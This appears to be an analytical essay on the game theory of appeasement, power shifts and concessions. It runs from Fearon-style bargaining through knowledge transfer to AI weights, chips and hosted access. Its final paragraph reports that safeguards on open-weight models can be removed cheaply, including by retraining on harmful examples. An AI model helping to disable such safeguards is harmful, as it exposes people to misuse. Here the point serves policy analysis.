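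Reassurance matters more when the aggressor takes each slice from a different victim. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an aggressor that attacks one victim while a second decides whether to help. The second victim would join the fight if it knew it would be next, so the aggressor can conquer both without resistance only while its aims are in doubt. Suppose a victim's loss is 1 from being conquered and 0.3 from fighting, and two victims who fight together are defeated with probability 0.3. The bystander's average loss from joining is then 0.6, so it stays out unless it thinks the chance of being next is above 60 percent.

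A higher cost of aggression can make this kind of division easier, because an aggressor that attacks despite the higher cost is more likely to have some special reason for wanting the first target. In the simplest version of the model, the aggressor's possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After an attack that costs 0.2, there is a 67 percent chance that the bystander is next, so it joins the fight. After an attack that costs 0.3, the chance is only 54 percent, and the bystander may stay out.

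### A stream of payments or a lump sum

A single large payment usually fails to secure peace, as Schwarz and Sonin (2004) explain in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*. Once the rival has the payment, it gains nothing more by keeping the peace, while war is at least as attractive as before and often more so. They mention one kind of exception, where the payment leaves the rival less to conquer, as in the legend that the Romans gave Attila all the gold in the city. A rival that receives payments continuously, however, loses the rest of them if it attacks. Schwarz and Sonin give the examples of medieval cities that paid stronger neighbors every year and the modest but regular tribute that the Mongols collected.

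In their model, the giver adjusts the rate of tribute continuously, a higher rate makes the rival stronger, and the rival can start a war at any time. The cheapest peaceful schedule keeps the rival just indifferent between attacking now and waiting a little longer. In one of their examples, war would bring the rival an average income of 1 + b/(b + 1), where b is the current rate of tribute. Tribute rises toward about 1.62, the level at which war would bring the rival no more than peace does. At that level, an extra unit of tribute adds only about 0.15 to what the rival could gain from war, so demands level off for much the same reason as in Fearon's defense-dominant case.

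If war would always bring the rival its current tribute plus 2, its demands keep rising. A giver that values every unit of income equally will still go on paying, since war would leave it facing similar losses plus the destruction. But if the giver has diminishing marginal utility, each further unit hurts more to lose. With the utility function and the discount factor of 0.9 that Schwarz and Sonin use, tribute has to rise by about 0.64 per period. The giver's loss of utility from paying then grows by a factor of about 1.9 per period, while discounting reduces it by only a tenth. The discounted sum of these losses is infinite, so the giver does better to fight at once, however destructive the war.

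Fearon also allows for diminishing marginal utility, yet his states remain at peace. The two models differ in what the giver can lose. Fearon's states divide a fixed territory, so concessions can at worst leave the giver with none of it. War can do the same immediately, and fighting brings further losses. A giver that dislikes risk therefore has an extra reason to avoid war. Fearon's proof requires only that the two states' combined utility from any peaceful division is at least as high as when one of them holds everything.

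In Schwarz and Sonin's example, combined utility instead falls without limit as the tribute grows, and war has a known outcome that caps the giver's losses. Fearon's assumptions seem to fit most territorial disputes better, since defeat in them can cost a state everything. Schwarz and Sonin's warning applies more to open-ended payments out of income, when a war would be painful but survivable. The infinite loss is an artifact of their utility function, but later payments could become unbearable even if the loss were finite.

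A rival can also extract more if it can divide its threat. Schwarz and Sonin consider a blackmailer that would itself lose from a war, so its threat of all-out war is not credible and brings in nothing. It can make a credible threat if it can take visible steps that each carry a small risk of war. If it would lose 4 per period in a war and the tribute is worth 1, a step with a 10 percent risk is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, while letting a refusal pass would bring it nothing because the victim would never pay again. By threatening to repeat such steps, the blackmailer can extract nearly everything the victim would lose in a war.

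Their historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have ruined him too, and the king at first ignored his demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few hints and fragments, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

A rival with nothing to gain from war may therefore still make demands. The model has other equilibria, including one in which nobody pays tribute, and a blackmailer that fails to punish a refusal loses its credibility. Tribute does not affect the balance of power in this part of the model, so this part doesn't show how divisible threats would change the pace of concessions that shift power.

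### Telling a stable peace from a slow defeat

Fearon's results suggest two things for a giver to watch: which side is dissatisfied, and whether successive demands shrink. Concessions tend to lead toward a stable balance if the rival pressing for more holds little and could plausibly get more by fighting. They tend to lead to the giver's elimination if the rival already holds most of the good and wants still more as its share grows.

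A giver can detect shrinking demands sooner than growing ones. In the example with b = 0.5, the fifth slice is about a third smaller than the first. With b = 1.5, it is only about 15 percent larger, which a government could easily mistake for noise. A giver therefore has reason to worry if demands hold steady over several rounds. With slices this small, it loses fairly little while finding out whether demands are shrinking or growing. Even with b = 1.5, state 2 gives up less than 0.04 of the good over five rounds, and its odds fall by about 5.5 percentage points.

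The size of the demands also depends on the giver's patience and cost of war, so it is an imperfect measure of the slope of p(x). If p(x) = x and war-weariness raises the giver's cost of war, c, from 1 to 1.5, each slice grows from 0.010 to 0.015 although the effect of territory on the odds hasn't changed. If a government can directly estimate how far each transfer has moved the military odds, that estimate is better evidence. It will be too low, though, if the government doesn't wait long enough between transfers for the rival to turn its gains into strength.

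The side making concessions may have some choice over what each one includes. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) finds that conceding part of a prize can help when it disproportionately reduces the opponent's incentive to fight. By the same reasoning, the best things to concede are those that the rival values highly but that add little to its odds of winning a fight.

A giver cannot stop a slow defeat just by recognizing it. At each step in Fearon's model, yielding the next slice is as good for the giver as fighting, so its threat to fight over a smaller slice is not credible. It has to change the situation, for example by fortifying what remains so that further losses have less effect on its odds of winning a war. It could also try to make the good harder to divide. When p(x) = x, allowing only fixed pieces of 0.02 would be enough to freeze the division, but it would lead to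 war if the rival were dissatisfied.

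## Using transfers or limits to offset a coming power shift

A leader whose progress is about to shift the military odds can give away part of its coming advantage or hold itself back, so that the laggard has less reason to attack first.

### How much power the leader has to give up

Suppose both states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits (d = 0.2). The leader's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today but will be 0.9 once its new technology is in service. War today is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period to the laggard. If the laggard waits, the leader will be able to secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise the laggard more than 0.28. The laggard therefore attacks now. The leader's chance of winning rises by 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.25 that follows from Powell's condition.

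If the leader shares some of the technology or deploys less of it, its odds might rise only to 0.75. It could then secure 0.60 by fighting, which leaves the laggard up to 0.40, as much as it would get by attacking now. At 0.75 or below, the motive for a preventive war can disappear.

The leader can also give away too much. If a transfer would push the leader's odds below 0.25, the laggard could later secure more than 0.60, leaving the leader with less than the 0.40 it can get from war today. The leader would rather fight than make that transfer. Any arrangement both states accept must therefore leave the leader's future odds between 0.25 and 0.75, which is its present odds plus or minus d/(1 − d).

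No division of the surplus from later peace makes that whole band safe, because the limits depend on who gets the surplus. The laggard can tolerate odds of 0.75 only if it will get all of the surplus, and the leader can tolerate odds of 0.25 only if all of it will go to the leader instead.

| Who gets the surplus from later peace | Future odds for the leader that both sides accept |
|---|---|
| The laggard | 0.50 to 0.75 |
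| Both, equally | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| The leader | 0.25 to 0.50 |

A leader that expects to dictate terms later cannot keep any increase in its odds. At the top of each range, the leader still gets 0.60 of the benefits, compared with 0.40 from war, because a stronger bargaining position makes up for the weaker military one. Freezing the odds at 0.5 is acceptable in all three cases, which is a reason to prefer simple limits when nobody knows how later bargaining will go.

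The band is narrower when war is less destructive. If war would destroy 10 percent of the benefits (d = 0.1), the band runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. If war would destroy more than about 29 percent, a laggard that expected the surplus would tolerate the full rise to 0.9, and the leader would not need to give up anything.

The laggard acts on its own estimate of the leader's future odds, so the leader should probably not aim for the top of the range. If the laggard will get the surplus, the leader loses 0.04 per period by aiming for 0.70 instead of 0.75, while it would lose 0.20 in a war. The extra concession is worth making if it removes a risk of war greater than one in five.

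### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux generalizes this reasoning. He shows that if states can bargain over whatever determines their power, and not just over territory or other benefits, shifts in power never lead to war, however large or fast they are.

His basic model has two periods, and each state suffers a one-off loss if they go to war. Suppose the states weight both periods equally, the loss is 0.1 for each, and the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.4 in the first period to 0.9 in the second. The declining state will fight at the outset, because fighting then is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to it and peace is worth at most 1. Under peace it can have the whole territory in the first period, but its threat to fight in the second will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

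Chadefaux then lets each offer include a division of capabilities, such as warships, which have no value except in war. The rising state can give up enough of them to hold its later odds of winning at 0.6. The declining state can then count on 0.3 in the second period, so receiving 0.8 of the territory in the first period gives it a total of 1.1. The rising state gets 0.2 and then 0.7, a total of 0.9, compared with 0.7 from war. It could instead keep later odds of 0.8, but only by handing over the entire territory in the first period. Such an offer always exists in this model, because the states can set the odds at any level and giving up capabilities is no loss in itself.

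States have sometimes made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The United States was on course to overtake the Royal Navy when it accepted limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and destroyed ships it had already built. Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria in 1769, and the partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria land to offset its relative loss. After 1945, France and Germany put coal and steel under a common authority, so that German recovery would not turn into a sudden military advantage.

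These cases show that states do bargain over power, but they are much weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars. Such measures can also fail. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops back 10 kilometers from the German border, and war followed within days. Chadefaux argues that successes are more common than they look, because a state that expects its growth to cause alarm may quietly decide not to grow. That seems plausible but is hard to check.

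He also identifies conditions under which war can still happen. In one case, the same good provides both benefits and power, as territory does, and the rising state is less patient than the declining one. Suppose the odds are even now, each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, and the rising state cares only about the first of two periods. War would bring the rising state 0.45, so it will concede at most 0.55 of the territory. Suppose also that a share of 0.55 gives the declining state only a 0.2 chance of winning a war in the second period. The declining state would then get 0.25 in that period, including the 0.05 that the rising state would yield to avoid war. Peace is therefore worth 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80 to the declining state, and war is worth 0.95, so it fights.

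A rising state that weighted both periods equally could concede 0.65 instead. If that share gave the declining state a 0.3 chance later, each state would get 1.00 from peace. Fearon's peaceful result for goods of this kind thus depends partly on his assumption that both states are equally patient. This point is difficult to apply because a government's patience is very hard to observe.

Third parties are another obstacle, since a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbor is weaker against all of them. Suppose conceding power to a declining state would give another neighbor a 0.55 chance of beating the rising state. If the rising state instead fights the declining one, it wins with probability 0.7, and the other neighbor's chance falls to 0.30. If it loses, that chance rises to 0.60. The neighbor's chance after a war therefore averages 0.39, which is 0.16 lower than after a concession.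 By Chadefaux's formula, a patient rising state prefers war if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are below 0.16. He leaves out alliances, which might change the result in either direction.

Domestic politics can also undermine these agreements. Many in the Japanese army and on the political right regarded the London Naval Agreement of 1930 as treason, and an assassin attacked Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. A leader also cannot bind a successor who values military strength for its own sake.

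### Paying a rising state to stop arming

A rising state usually has to spend money to turn its growth into military strength, and a declining state may be able to persuade it not to by making concessions. Frendem and colleagues call this a grand bargain. The declining state offers the rising state a larger share than the rising state's present strength requires and repeats the offer in every period, and the rising state stops arming.

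In the model, the rising state chooses in each period whether to arm. Arming immediately raises its odds of winning a war by a fixed amount, until it is certain to win. The declining state then proposes a division or fights. Suppose the declining state's odds start at 0.6, war reduces each side's benefits by 0.1 in every period, and δ is 0.9. If each round of arming costs the rising state 0.3 and adds 0.04 to its odds, 15 rounds would make it certain to win.

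After the first round, war is worth 0.46 per period to the declining state. Making small concessions while the rival completes its build-up is worth slightly less, about 0.45, because the concessions have to cover the cost of the arming. Both states can do better than war with a permanent division that gives the declining state between 0.50 and 0.69. If the declining state gets 0.60, for example, the rising state gets 0.40, compared with about 0.31 from arming once and then facing a war.

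Whether each side keeps its promise depends on how the other would respond to a breach. If the rising state took the generous offer and armed anyway, its odds in a war would improve before the declining state could respond. The declining state would still fight, because it would prefer war to making concessions in all 14 remaining rounds. If the declining state cut its offer, the rising state would start arming again, which would lead to the war that both wanted to avoid.

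The threat of war therefore weakens as the remaining shift gets smaller. With these numbers, the declining state would fight over a new round of arming as long as at least 13 more rounds remained after it. With 12 left, it would go back to making small concessions, and its threat could no longer stop the rising state from breaking the bargain. The declining state can wait a little before proposing a grand bargain, but not until the transition is nearly over.

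Economic growth can also raise the rising state's odds without deliberate arming. In this example, growth could shift those odds by up to 0.19 in total before the two sides had to renegotiate a fixed division.

The main historical case is the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia, where Russian expansion seemed to threaten British rule in India. Frendem and colleagues classify the British concessions of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement, since each dealt with a single dispute and did not limit Russian military power. Russian railways then increased the threat. A line reached Tashkent in 1898, and Russia planned to extend it to the Afghan border, where the railway could have supplied a huge army.

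Edward Grey, who later became foreign secretary, set out three options in 1902. Britain could resist Russia everywhere, settle all the Asian disputes together, or keep making separate concessions, a policy he called "intolerable". Others doubted that any settlement would last. Lord Curzon, the viceroy of India, thought no government with Russia's advantages would ever limit its expansion. In 1904, several cabinet members argued for war after the Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats.

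The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran. Russia agreed not to seek a port on the Indian Ocean or build railways in the British sphere, and its foreign minister told the British that a Russian move in Afghanistan would be an act of war. Russia later dropped its plan for the railway to the Afghan border and made no further significant demands in Central Asia.

The documents fit the model's prediction that war and a grand bargain are possible under the same conditions, since British officials considered both at the same time and for the same reasons. But Japan had just defeated Russia, and Britain and Russia both had growing reasons to worry about Germany, so Russia might have become less demanding even without the convention. There was also little time to see whether the convention worked, because the Soviet government denounced the tsarist treaties in 1918.

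### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer a laggard knowledge in return for staying out of a technology race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models such a bargain between two states developing AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons.

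In each period of the model, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the transformative one, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and imposes a continuing loss on the other state. Neither state knows how far away that discovery is.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader keeps the last, transformative discovery for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both permanently go back to acting independently, which usually means racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one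 state is experimenting and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested.

Paying the laggard in money can fail where sharing discoveries succeeds. If the leader pays but shares nothing, the gap widens with each discovery until the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the payments. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. A lump sum wouldn't help, since the laggard could take it and continue racing. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to comply.

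Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the transformative one is far off. In some cases, payments work but sharing does not.

In the model, when ordinary discoveries are worth little, a race is easiest to avoid if the laggard is hopelessly behind, because it then gives up without any deal. If they are worth more, even a distant laggard keeps researching, and a bargain may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, research costs 1 per period, each discovery that only one state has is worth 0.9 per period to it, and the transformative discovery brings the winner 1 and costs the loser 4 per period. If the laggard is one discovery behind, its chance of winning is too high for it to accept a deal. At a gap of two, both sides cooperate. At three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its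 discoveries to itself.

Raising the stakes can make cooperation easier. If losing the race lowered a player's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would never share because it would have too little to fear from a race.

The laggard in this model can race or stop but cannot attack, which limits the model's use for studying war. Stafford and Trager suggest conflict and sabotage as extensions. Their bargain guarantees that the leader gets the transformative technology first. If that would raise the leader's military odds from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the example at the start of this section, a laggard that could attack would still have reason to do so. To remove that reason, the shared knowledge would have to strengthen the laggard enough to keep the leader's odds at 0.75 or below.

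### Hidden cheating

All these bargains depend on each side learning, at some point, whether the other has kept its word. Stafford and Trager test how much this matters with a version of their model in which the laggard can do research in secret. The laggard cannot openly use what it discovers, and an accident would expose it. In some cases the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share. But the deal survives if the transformative discovery is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough, because secret research is then not worthwhile.

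In the other version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to share one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when the date comes, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. In each version, only one side's conduct is hidden, so the results do not show that a deal would hold if both sides could cheat unseen.

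Stafford and Trager also argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and resources that others would notice, so only small-scale cheating is likely to stay hidden. The band of safe transfers shows how much hidden cheating a bargain can withstand. If the laggard can tolerate future odds of 0.75 for the leader and the agreed limit holds them at 0.65, a secret gain of 0.10 would not make the laggard regret having waited. Chadefaux similarly argues that although the coal and steel authority could not physically stop Germany from rearming, its monitoring would have given France early warning, and its detailed rules would have made a sustained breach look deliberate.

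More information can calm a rival or provoke it. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may take greater risks to keep up, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. But if the state that is behind is able to attack, learning this may lead it to attack instead.

A leader that limits itself without an agreement also needs to know how much time it has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead. The second is shorter if the follower is now advancing faster than the leader did. A leader that fears the technology itself may hold back without an agreement. In one pattern of behavior in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the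 leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up.

### More arming and capabilities that come in one piece

A transfer may also lead both sides to arm more. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between consumption and weapons. A better general-purpose technology makes a country more productive at both. If conflict breaks out, the countries fight over their combined output, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons.

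Camacho and colleagues conclude that leaders are more likely to block transfers when the gap is large and conflict is likely, and data on patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018 fit that pattern. Suppose conflict is certain and the leader has 10 units of effective resources to the laggard's 1. The laggard puts its one unit into weapons. If a transfer doubles the laggard's resources, it puts both units into weapons, and the leader raises its own arming from about 2.3 units to 2.9. The transfer lowers the leader's payoff from about 5.4 to 4.2.

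This is a good reason to count extra arming as a drawback of a transfer. It does not show that transfers fail to prevent war, because the model assumes a fixed probability of conflict that no transfer can change. Similarly, the patent data show when technology flows from leaders to laggards, but not whether that flow prevents war.

The offset may also be impossible to size correctly, because some capabilities cannot be divided. A state either has a working nuclear weapon or does not, and a leader cannot hand over part of its experience or morale. Suppose the leader's odds will be 0.9 if it keeps such a capability and 0.2 if it gives it up to the laggard, both of which are outside the band. Drawing lots for the capability would give the leader average odds of about 0.55, but the loser would want to fight before the result took effect, as with lots drawn for territory.

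Chadefaux replies that intangible strengths mostly work by making material ones more effective, so the leader can adjust the material side instead. He suggests a formula in which the odds are a weighted product of the two. With equal weights, the odds are the square root of the product of material and intangible strength. A leader with 0.9 of each has odds of 0.9 and can lower them to 0.75 by cutting its material strength to about 0.63, for instance by withdrawing troops or scrapping ships. This would not work for a capability that could win a war by itself, because cutting the leader's other forces would barely change the odds.

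## How territory, hardware and knowledge differ as concessions

A party that cannot make a concession of one capability small enough to be safe may still be able to concede a different good. Fearon's bargaining model was built around territory. When a border moves, one state gains exactly the land that the other loses, both can see where the new line runs, and they can move it back later. Hardware such as ships or computer chips has these properties only partly, and knowledge hardly has them at all.

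| Property | Territory | Hardware | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the giver lose what it gives? | Yes | Yes, though it may be able to build more | No |
| Can the giver take it back? | Only by agreement or force | Only by agreement or force, but it can stop spare parts and later deliveries | No, but it can withhold what it has not yet taught |
| How finely does it divide? | Very finely, except at places such as rivers and ridges | Into units | Into lessons, which may be useless until the set is complete |
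| Can both sides see and measure the transfer? | Yes | Yes at delivery, less easily afterward | Often not |
| Can the receiver pass it on? | Only by giving it up | Only by giving it up | Yes, while keeping it |
| How soon does it add to power? | Once the receiver has fortified or exploited it | Once the receiver has trained people to use it | Often after years, but quickly if it comes in a usable form |

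For territory that does not divide safely, Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights.

### What the giver keeps and what it loses

When a patient state makes a concession to a rival, its main loss is a lower chance of winning a war against that rival. Teaching the rival to build something can cause this loss even though the state can still build it too.

In the earlier example, with p(x) = x, δ = 0.9 and a one-off cost of war of 1, the giver would yield land that raised the rival's odds by at most 0.010 in one period. If it concedes knowledge instead, which raises the rival's odds but leaves the giver's own benefits unchanged for that period, the limit is c(1 − δ)²/δ, or about 0.011. At δ = 0.99, the two limits differ by only 1 percent.

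The receiver can also pass the knowledge on without losing it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan later apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. A state that concedes knowledge to one rival therefore has to consider everyone that rival might supply.

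### Concessions that nobody can return

In Fearon's model, a state that holds more territory than its military position can support gives some back. A rival cannot return a method it has learned, so if the state that shared the method conceded too much, the two sides can restore the balance only with some other good, such as land or limits on weapons.

Knowledge can still decay after it is given away. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that much of the skill needed to design nuclear weapons exists only in people, so if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of such skill as part of dismantling a weapons complex. But the giver can't cause this decay by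 itself, because it depends on what the receiver does with its own experts.

Irreversibility also limits how states can enforce a deal. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Neither can punish the other by withdrawing what it has already given, so the only penalty is to withhold future increases. If both moved to full cooperation immediately, neither would have anything left to withhold, and each would do better by letting the other cooperate alone. They therefore have to increase cooperation in steps.

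In one example, a player who cooperates at level c loses c²/2 and gains 1 for each unit of the other's cooperation. Both would do best at level 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50 and then to about 0.56, and approaches 0.80 without reaching it. Close to level 1, a further joint increase brings almost no net gain, while a player still gains a lot by holding back. More patient players get closer to 1 but never reach it. Two states trading secrets under similar conditions would never share everything.

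### When only the last piece counts

Half a province still has value, whereas a weapon design that lacks one essential component may be worthless. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) similarly assumes that a partial copy of an AI model's weights is far less valuable than a full one.

Suppose the know-how for a weapon comes in five parts. The first four leave the rival's chance of winning a war at 0.40, and the fifth raises it to 0.75. As in the earlier example with d = 0.2, a patient giver that sets the later terms can tolerate a chance of at most 0.65. It can hand over the first four parts, but these do nothing for a dissatisfied rival, which has no reason to stay peaceful unless it expects the fifth. The giver would rather fight than hand over the fifth, so gradual appeasement fails here even though the knowledge can be divided.

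The first four parts may not be harmless either, because the rival might work out the fifth. In the secret Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. The title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates that they succeeded. A giver that relies on withholding the last part needs to estimate how long the rival would take to work it out.

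### Skill and equipment slow the receiver down

A written design is not enough to produce a working weapon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Dennis argues that lacking tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons program, but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures.

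The Soviet Union had documents from inside the Manhattan Project, supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still had to rediscover many American practices and needed four years to build a nuclear industry, slightly longer than the original project had taken. American designers had similar trouble when Livermore opened in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. They had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, although the new materials and designs they were trying may have contributed. According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

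Dennis's cases show fairly clearly that transferred knowledge does not turn into power at once, but less clearly how much time it saves. He thinks the Chinese gift did little to speed up Pakistan's program, though nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without it, and he worked without classified sources.

Advanced conventional weapons may also have become harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, contrast this with China's struggle to match American jet fighters. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made imitation hard enough to offset the help that globalization and better communications give imitators.

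The need for skill and equipment can spread what would otherwise be a sudden jump in the odds over several years. The giver then has time to respond, though a patient giver still has to account for the whole eventual rise. A receiver can shorten the delay by hiring experts, as Iran apparently did with a former Soviet weapons scientist.

Sometimes the skill is built into a product. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories can now buy a machine and learn to operate it. If one state gives another such a machine, the receiver doesn't have to acquire the original skill first, so its power may grow much sooner than if it had been given a set of instructions.

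### An expert and a novice who can leave

A giver cannot reclaim knowledge, so its remaining leverage is the knowledge it has not yet shared. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) analyzes this kind of leverage in a model of a firm that trains a worker.

In the working-paper version, Garicano and Rayo (2013) describe an expert who can pass on any amount of knowledge at any time, at no cost. The novice starts with no knowledge and no money. In each period, they can trade knowledge for cash, and the novice then produces output that rises with what he knows. Neither can make a binding promise about later periods. The novice can leave at any time and keep what he has learned, so only the prospect of learning more keeps him there.

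A novice who learned everything from an expert on the first day would have no reason to pay her, but he needs some knowledge to produce anything he could pay with. The expert therefore gives him some knowledge for free, then takes all his output as payment for each further lesson until she has taught him everything.

Suppose a fully trained novice produces 1 per period and the current novice is n periods away from full knowledge. If he leaves, he keeps his present output from now on. If he stays, he gets nothing for n periods and then 1 per period. He stays only if his present output is no more than δⁿ. The expert teaches him up to that limit, so his output grows at the discount rate.

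If n periods separate the free gift from the last lesson, the expert collects n payments. Each is worth δⁿ when discounted back to the start, for a total of nδⁿ. Longer training brings more payments but makes each one worth less. The total is highest when n = 1/|ln δ|, where δⁿ equals 1/e, or about 0.37, for any δ. Under this 1/e rule, the expert begins by teaching the novice, for free, just enough to produce about 37 percent of what a fully trained person would.

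At a continuously compounded discount rate of 10 percent, output takes ten years to grow from 1/e to 1, because e^(0.1 × 10) = e. With yearly compounding, it takes about 10.5 years. At a continuous rate of 5 percent, it takes 20 years, so more patient people train more slowly. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) adds the apprentice's effort to the model. Training still lasts 1 divided by the interest rate, in years, if the employer overworks the apprentice only at unskilled tasks, but it is shorter if she also overworks him at skilled tasks.

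The expert's slow teaching schedule is wasteful. At a 10 percent discount rate, teaching everything on the first day would create value equal to ten years of full output. Under her schedule, she and the novice each get about 3.7 years' worth, and the other 2.6 are lost to delay.

Garicano and Rayo apply the model to Danone, a French food company that formed a joint venture in 1996 with Wahaha, a Chinese maker of milk drinks. Wahaha wanted to learn Danone's technology. By 2007 it could make all the drinks by itself, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel business. Danone owned 51 percent of the venture but lost its court cases in China. In 2009 it accepted a $300 million settlement that left the intellectual property with Wahaha. Garicano and Rayo think Danone relied too heavily on its legal rights and should have limited from the start what its partner could do alone.

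### Why a rival state is not a novice

The expert does not mind when the novice leaves at the end, because she has already collected her payments. A state that shares knowledge in exchange for peace is worse off, because it has nothing left to offer once its rival has learned the most. On the ten-year schedule, its leverage would last about ten years unless it kept making new discoveries, as the leader does in Stafford and Trager's model.

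A novice who quits can only work alone, but a rival can attack, and each lesson may improve its chances of winning. The giver would therefore have to pace its lessons according to what the rival could gain from war, which may allow a first gift much smaller than 37 percent, or none at all. Unlike the novice, who depends entirely on the expert, the rival may also be able to learn through research or espionage.

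Garicano and Rayo consider a novice who competes with the expert. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the expert loses half a unit of output for every unit the novice gains. By their formula, the free gift shrinks from 0.37 to about 0.13, and training lengthens from about 9.5 periods to 19.5. As the expert's loss approaches a full unit, training length approaches infinity. Military odds are that limiting case, because the giver loses every percentage point the rival gains. A state therefore has no reason of this kind to teach purely military knowledge. It might still do so to prevent a war, but the model does not include war.

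The novice is also too poor to pay the full value of the knowledge in advance. If he could, the expert would sell him all of it at once. Many rival states could afford to pay a lot, so a government that releases knowledge slowly for security needs a different justification from the expert's. The 1/e rule also requires that knowledge become useful gradually. If nothing works until the last piece arrives, the novice can't earn anything to pay for it.

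The expert has more leverage if the knowledge works best with something she owns, such as a factory. Suppose the novice could produce only 40 percent as much without the factory. Even after she has taught him everything, she can charge him 60 percent of his output in every period he uses it.

### Weights, methods, chips and hosted access

A state can supply AI capability to a rival by handing over a model's weights, teaching its training methods or selling chips. It can also offer hosted access, in which the rival's users send requests to a model that runs on the supplying state's computers.

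| Property | Model weights | Training methods | Chips | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the giver lose what it gives? | No | No | Yes, though it may be able to make more | Only the computing time |
| Can the giver take it back? | No | No | Not without force or consent, but it can stop later shipments | Yes, though the user keeps past answers |
| How finely does it divide? | Poorly within one model, but the giver can choose an older or weaker one | Into techniques, some of which work only together | Into units | By user, task and amount of use |
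| Can both sides see and measure the transfer? | The handover, but not later copies | Hardly | At delivery, less easily after resale | The provider can log use |
| Can the receiver pass it on? | Yes, while keeping it | Yes, while keeping it | By reselling chips or renting out their use | By sharing accounts or answers |
| How soon does it add to power? | Quickly, if the receiver has enough chips | After the receiver has trained its own models | After installation | Almost at once, while access lasts |

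Weights are more like the DNA-copying machine than a bomb blueprint, because the receiver can use the results of training without knowing how to repeat it. Gilli and Gilli's argument about imitation therefore seems to apply better to advanced chips than to weights, which anyone with the whole file can copy exactly. But the receiver cannot learn from the weights alone how to build the next model, and the weights lose much of their military value as newer models surpass them. Training methods may matter for longer, though they probably depend more on tacit skill.

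The giver also can't attach lasting conditions to weights. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that copies of a released model spread quickly and that changing its behavior takes little expertise or money. Thousands of versions without safeguards are already available online. Developers have tried to make models resist such changes, but people can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

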